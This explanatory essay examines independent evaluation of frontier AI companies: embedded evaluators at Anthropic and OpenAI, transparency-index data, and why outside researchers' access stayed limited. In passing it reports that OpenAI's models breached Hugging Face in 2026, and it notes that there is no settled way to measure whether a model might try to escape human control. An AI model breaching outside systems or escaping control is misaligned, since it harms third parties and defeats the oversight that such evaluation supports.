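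### The dispute over independence

OpenAI's critics mainly object that Altman promised more than the company delivered. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, because an outsider may not know which questions to ask.

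OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing important safety claims. Assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list.

The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with a pilot, but it does not explain why OpenAI promised employee-like access in September. Anthropic faced the same lack of standards and still gave METR broader access. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and considers the four organizations credible, but he concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

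Security is a better reason to limit evaluators' access. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. A company could reasonably refuse to send its secrets to METR's servers. These incidents are a much weaker reason to restrict conversations with employees on the company's premises, where the evaluators use its computers.

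Gyges makes a more basic objection to Anthropic's arrangement, that METR is too small and too close to the company, and has no authority over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Both have daily access, but the evaluators have less power. A regulator can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot send it away after a critical report. METR can publish criticism, but Anthropic can ignore it and stop cooperating. Still, METR's published disagreements are evidence that it will not simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent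 Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. So far it has produced useful, informed criticism that does not bind the company.

Better access alone would not be enough, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator could read every company document and still publish a verdict that nobody else can check. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Her company is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

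Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible instead of just certifying a company's safety claims. Many of those claims are too vague to verify, and scientists have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If evaluators publish the details, other companies can copy useful safety methods and outside scientists can challenge the conclusions. Readers can also judge whether an evaluator was thorough or lenient with the company.

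She accepted that redactions would make complete openness impossible. METR's November assessment showed how much redactions can limit openness, even with a cooperative company and some of the best access any evaluator has had. As a possible compromise, a second evaluator could see the evidence behind the redactions and publish its own interpretation. The public still could not check that evidence, but it would no longer depend on one team's judgment.

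### Who remains outside

Embedding evaluators does little for the people Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect with safe harbors in 2024, including people unknown to the company. An embedded evaluator needs the company's invitation and usually a team that can spend weeks or months on its premises. METR provided two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks without payment, which a small nonprofit would struggle to do.

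Few newspapers would let the subject of an investigation approve their reporters, read the story in advance and remove evidence from it. Academics could accept some of these terms more easily, but a doctoral student who must publish her data would take a serious risk if the company could redact most of it.

Evaluators inside AI companies and independent researchers also study different subjects. METR's access to Anthropic does not help a researcher who sends a chatbot two hundred jailbreak prompts about self-harm, and the company can still close her account. The announced pilots do not help someone who wants to test whether a model ranks job applicants by race.

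Embedded evaluators could still help outsiders settle some disputes. With access to Anthropic's records, for example, an evaluator could find out which of Claude's safeguards were running during the nonprofit's test of voting information. But the evaluator's project would have to include that question, and the evaluator might need the company's approval to publish the answer.

In its letter, the Forum says companies should treat embedding as a complement to broader access for independent researchers, not a replacement for it. Transluce agrees and says it will keep supporting efforts to expand access for others. The two kinds of testing can also inform each other. For example, an outsider may notice that a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice, and an embedded evaluator may then be able to find out whether the company already knew.

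## Why outside access stayed limited

The agreements of fall 2026 gave a few organizations inside access to two AI companies, while most researchers still had only the accounts that any customer can buy. People blame the limited access on the law, the companies' fear of embarrassment, the need for security, a shortage of auditors, or governments. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about who gets access and when.

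The best long-running data comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford, MIT and Princeton began publishing in 2023. They score AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they tell the public, such as whether a company explains how researchers can get free credits. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores for all three editions.

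| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Companies that agreed to write their own reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Not asked |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 14 of 19 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 7 of 23 |

Transparency scores rose in 2024 largely because a change of method let companies add unpublished information to their reports. The lower 2025 scores are not directly comparable with those from 2024, since the team kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that participation fell from 74% to 30%, which is harder to attribute to changes in method. Some companies also stopped disclosing particular facts. For example, OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025.

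The index measures disclosure, not access, and a company could publish a great deal without admitting any auditors. Longpre, Klyman and others who worked on it also campaign for safe harbors. But they publish the evidence behind each score, so a company that disagrees can point to any mistake.

### Fear of legal liability

A researcher who breaks a company's terms may face a contract, computer-fraud or copyright claim, and defending herself could cost more than her project, even if she wins. Longpre and colleagues report that many researchers wait to see what happens to the first person who tries a new kind of test, then copy whatever that person did without facing consequences. A single threat could therefore deter dozens of other researchers.

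If liability were the main cause of limited access, outsiders would rarely test closed products whose terms forbid it, and they would test more once the law became more permissive. Platform research fits this pattern fairly well. For example, AlgorithmWatch ended its Instagram study after one ambiguous message from Facebook.

Legal risk is a poor explanation for the limits on outside access to AI models. Academics have published many jailbreaks of ChatGPT and its rivals under their own names, and by late 2024 no AI company had sued anyone for damages or an injunction over its usage restrictions. Between 2021 and 2024, the Supreme Court, the Justice Department and the Copyright Office all took positions that reduced the legal risk, but companies did not offer deeper access in response. The Copyright Office concluded that the companies' control of their services, rather than Section 1201, held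 researchers back.

Researchers' choice of models is weaker evidence that legal risk deters them than it seems. Bucknall and Trager found that company researchers mostly studied their employers' own models, while academics almost never had one of their own to study. Fear of lawsuits would push academics toward open-weight models, which need no account, but so would wanting to examine a model's internals. Changing liability law would not let them examine the internals of a closed model.

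Published papers come only from researchers who went ahead, so they can't show how many others gave up. Fear of legal consequences probably led some researchers to abandon projects or choose milder tests. It can't explain why companies withheld fine-tuning access, internal records or unreleased models, which no researcher could have used without the companies' help.

### Bad publicity and lawsuits

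A company can have more to lose than to gain from an outside test. Few people notice if the auditor finds nothing wrong, but if she finds a serious flaw, the company may lose customers or face a lawsuit in which her report is evidence. X blamed lost advertising on a nonprofit's research, and Disney and Universal filled most of their complaint against Midjourney with examples of its output. Managers may therefore prefer fewer tests even when they have no scandal to hide.

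If this were the main cause, companies would publish flattering results more readily than unflattering ones. They would also say the least about subjects being litigated, and companies that sell to the public would be more secretive than those whose business customers ask for assurance.

The index supports all three predictions. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only four evaluated the risks before release and reported the results at launch. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave companies an average of 62% for disclosure about capabilities and 24% for risks. Training data, the subject of many copyright lawsuits, was among the areas where companies disclosed the least in 2025, with an average score of 15% for its size, makeup and availability. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other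 businesses.

Marketing explains some of this, because capability scores help sell a model and companies would publish them even if they had no fear of embarrassment. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the four developers that reported risks at launch, even though they attract more press attention than almost any others.

Bad publicity can even lead a company to grant more access. After OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic promised evaluators more access within months. Once the public knows about an incident, refusing to let outsiders investigate may look worse than whatever they would find. A company worried about its reputation therefore has reason to admit a few respected evaluators on negotiated terms, with a chance to see their reports first, and to keep everyone else out, which is close to what the two companies did.

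### Security and privacy

One careless auditor could expose a model's weights or its users' private conversations. Companies also worry that small disclosures could become dangerous when combined. Google told the index team that figures on computing power, together with a model's design and a summary of its training data, could help competitors or bad actors reconstruct its methods.

If security were the main reason for limiting outside access, companies would tightly restrict model weights and user conversations but more freely share information that would be useless to a thief. Companies with similar secrets would also set similar limits on access.

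Companies withhold much harmless information along with the most dangerous material. Wan and colleagues found that only five of the 13 companies disclosed how outside researchers could get credits, and only five named the organizations they had hired to evaluate risks. Only Amazon and IBM revealed whether they gave some outsiders special access and roughly how many. An attacker would gain almost nothing from any of this information. Yet eight companies described how they protect their weights from theft, which a security-minded company might be expected to keep secret.

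IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything, but IBM had less to protect. It estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million in total, and anyone could download the weights. Meta is a better test. It also released its flagship model's weights, so secrecy could not protect them from theft, yet its score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025.

The companies often gave a different reason for secrecy. Anthropic's standard explanation, given for 27 of the 100 indicators, was that it wanted to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. This is a legitimate reason not to publish information, but it is weaker when the information would go only to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

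Security and privacy are reasons not to give outsiders copies of closed models or let them browse other people's chats. Neither concern explains why companies ban accounts without giving a reason or leave applications unanswered. Security also didn't have to delay embedded evaluation until 2026, since the company computers and office space that Anthropic gave METR required no new technology.

### Too few auditors

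Companies that want an audit may struggle to find a competent auditor, because people who can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities are scarce and AI companies want to hire them too. The testing methods are also immature. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, says many evaluations don't measure how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its answers vary from one prompt to another (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

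If a shortage of auditing staff were the main reason access stayed limited, companies would be offering access that went unused, and access would grow as auditors hired more people.

In a 2024 public online discussion of Anthropic's safety policy, staff of Anthropic and METR disagreed about why outside access was limited. An Anthropic employee wrote that he knew of no third party able to carry out a strong audit of the company. He cited METR's statement *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, which says that nobody should consider METR to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. In his view, the option of a third-party audit did not yet exist, so Anthropic had not lacked ambition.

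A critic replied that METR had blamed confidentiality agreements and poor access, not a lack of skill. Someone from METR then accepted part of Anthropic's case, saying that METR was short of capacity and could not promise thorough tests for every leading company at short notice. But METR considered the companies' willingness to share access and information "a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise".

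The METR reply also listed work METR could do with few people: commenting on a company's proposed tests, going through a checklist of good practice, or placing an employee inside the company to observe. The reply added that it would be misleading to conclude that Anthropic would love more outside oversight but could find nobody useful to provide it.

Two years later, Anthropic did the last thing on that list and more. The timing supports METR's side of the argument. Access expanded within months of a public incident, too quickly for a new supply of auditors to have caused it, and METR found the staff once Anthropic granted access. The comparison is imperfect because METR may have had more capacity in 2026 than in 2024.

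The shortage explanation is even weaker for accountability audits. Birhane and colleagues found 341 academic papers on auditing published over five years. The NYU team had a working tool and thousands of volunteers when Facebook disabled its accounts. These researchers were available, and many needed little more than continued access to their accounts.

Evaluators' capacity may become a tighter limit now that companies are inviting them in. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a field this small. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. Curi also reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR, and that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing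 evaluators too close to the leading companies. AI companies and safety officials respond that the field has always been small and that people from the companies are well suited to the work.

The main problem with funding is where the money comes from. Even a $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue only 0.2% of that revenue. But an auditor who relies on that company's fees is less independent, and METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs. The alternative is mostly philanthropy, which Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls unpredictable and insufficient.

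Under the plan, leading AI companies would pay into a common fund, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help start. This would make it harder for one company to punish an auditor for a critical report. It would offer less protection to someone who criticized the whole industry, unless people outside the industry decided who received the money.

### What governments chose in 2023

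In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, and to encourage others to report flaws afterwards. The companies could choose the outside testers.

At an AI safety summit hosted by the British government at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading companies and several governments agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes to do this work, and in 2024 the US institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST, the standards agency that housed the US institute, said evaluations under the agreements would build on the voluntary commitments.

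These arrangements suited people who test for dangerous capabilities and need access to unreleased models. A government institute can offer a company a single partner, secure facilities and staff with security clearances. Accountability auditors needed protection while testing live products and freedom to publish without the company's consent. In the 2023 commitments, companies promised them only to encourage reports of flaws, and have mostly done so through reward programs with narrow rules.

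The Ada Lovelace Institute and a dozen other organizations objected at the summit. Their statement, which Longpre and colleagues quote, said that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework". The gap later widened when, in February 2025, the government renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The governments had a reasonable case for voluntary agreements, which they could get in months. Legislation takes years and might have produced rules for models that were already obsolete. The EU, for example, passed the Digital Services Act in 2022, but its procedure for accessing internal platform data had not produced any research by May 2026.

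The pattern of access is what one would expect if the choice of 2023 were the main cause. Dangerous-capability testers gained access that accountability auditors did not. The British and American institutes received several versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, which no journalist or academic auditor is known to have been offered. Outsiders also did better where a law gave them rights. In Berlin, a nonprofit used a legal right to get data that X had refused to provide.

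But governments did not forbid companies to admit anyone else. Facebook had already shut out the NYU team in 2021, and X ended free access in February 2023. The policy choice explains who got in better than why companies wanted to keep others out. Its main effect was to leave the decision to companies that had their own reasons to limit access. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years and now runs the auditing nonprofit AVERI, says companies "kind of write their own rules".

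Companies still have discretion over outside reviews. The Frontier Model Forum says its members may engage outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, which leaves each member to decide when and how deeply to involve them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's current safety policy requires an outside review of a risk report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted", so the company helps decide when the requirement applies.

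In September 2026, the White House still favored self-policing. One official told Curi that the companies had the most expertise and that their leaders "are not 12-year-olds". Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, welcomed the companies' new disclosures but said that relying on their goodwill was not enough.

### What security researchers and financial auditors have

Software companies once treated security researchers with similar suspicion. In 2001 a recording industry group warned the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues about publishing ways to defeat its digital watermarks, and the researchers withdrew their paper from a conference. It took until 2022 for the Justice Department to tell prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research.

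Security researchers had an advantage during those two decades. They could often buy a product, test it at home and publish any flaw the maker ignored. Criminals might find the same flaw, so a company had good reason to pay for an early report. A working attack was also hard to dispute, and the company could usually fix the problem with an update.

Raji and colleagues point to finance as a field where the law makes companies give auditors access. Listed companies must publish audited accounts, and an auditor who cannot see the records can refuse to approve the accounts. The company still pays the auditor, and this has gone badly wrong. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 with accounts its auditor had approved, Congress created a board to inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies.

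| Condition | Software security research | Financial auditing | AI auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access without the company's goodwill | Often, by buying the product | Required by law | Mostly limited to open-weight models and public products |
| Agreed test | Whether the attack works | Accounting standards | Few settled standards |
| If the company refuses to cooperate | The researcher may publish anyway | The auditor can withhold approval | The evaluator can say so, usually without further consequences |
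| Oversight of auditors | Mostly reputation | A regulator | Voluntary standards |
| Funding | Bounties and salaries | Fees for a required service | Grants and company contracts |

The table makes AI auditing look stronger than it is in one respect, because even a good report may change nothing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions. A bank may refuse to lend to a company with bad accounts, but few customers have a comparable rule for AI models.

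Illinois has adopted part of the financial approach. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. The law will create steady demand for auditors, which could attract people and money to the field. Developers will still commission the audits, so the law's effect will depend heavily on how strictly the state judges auditors' independence.

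Even if AI auditing copied financial auditing perfectly, it would still leave out most of the researchers in these disputes. A reporter has no right to inspect a company's books and has to rely on what the auditor publishes. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice is more like a security researcher, except that she can't buy a closed model and test it at home, so she needs the company to leave her account open.
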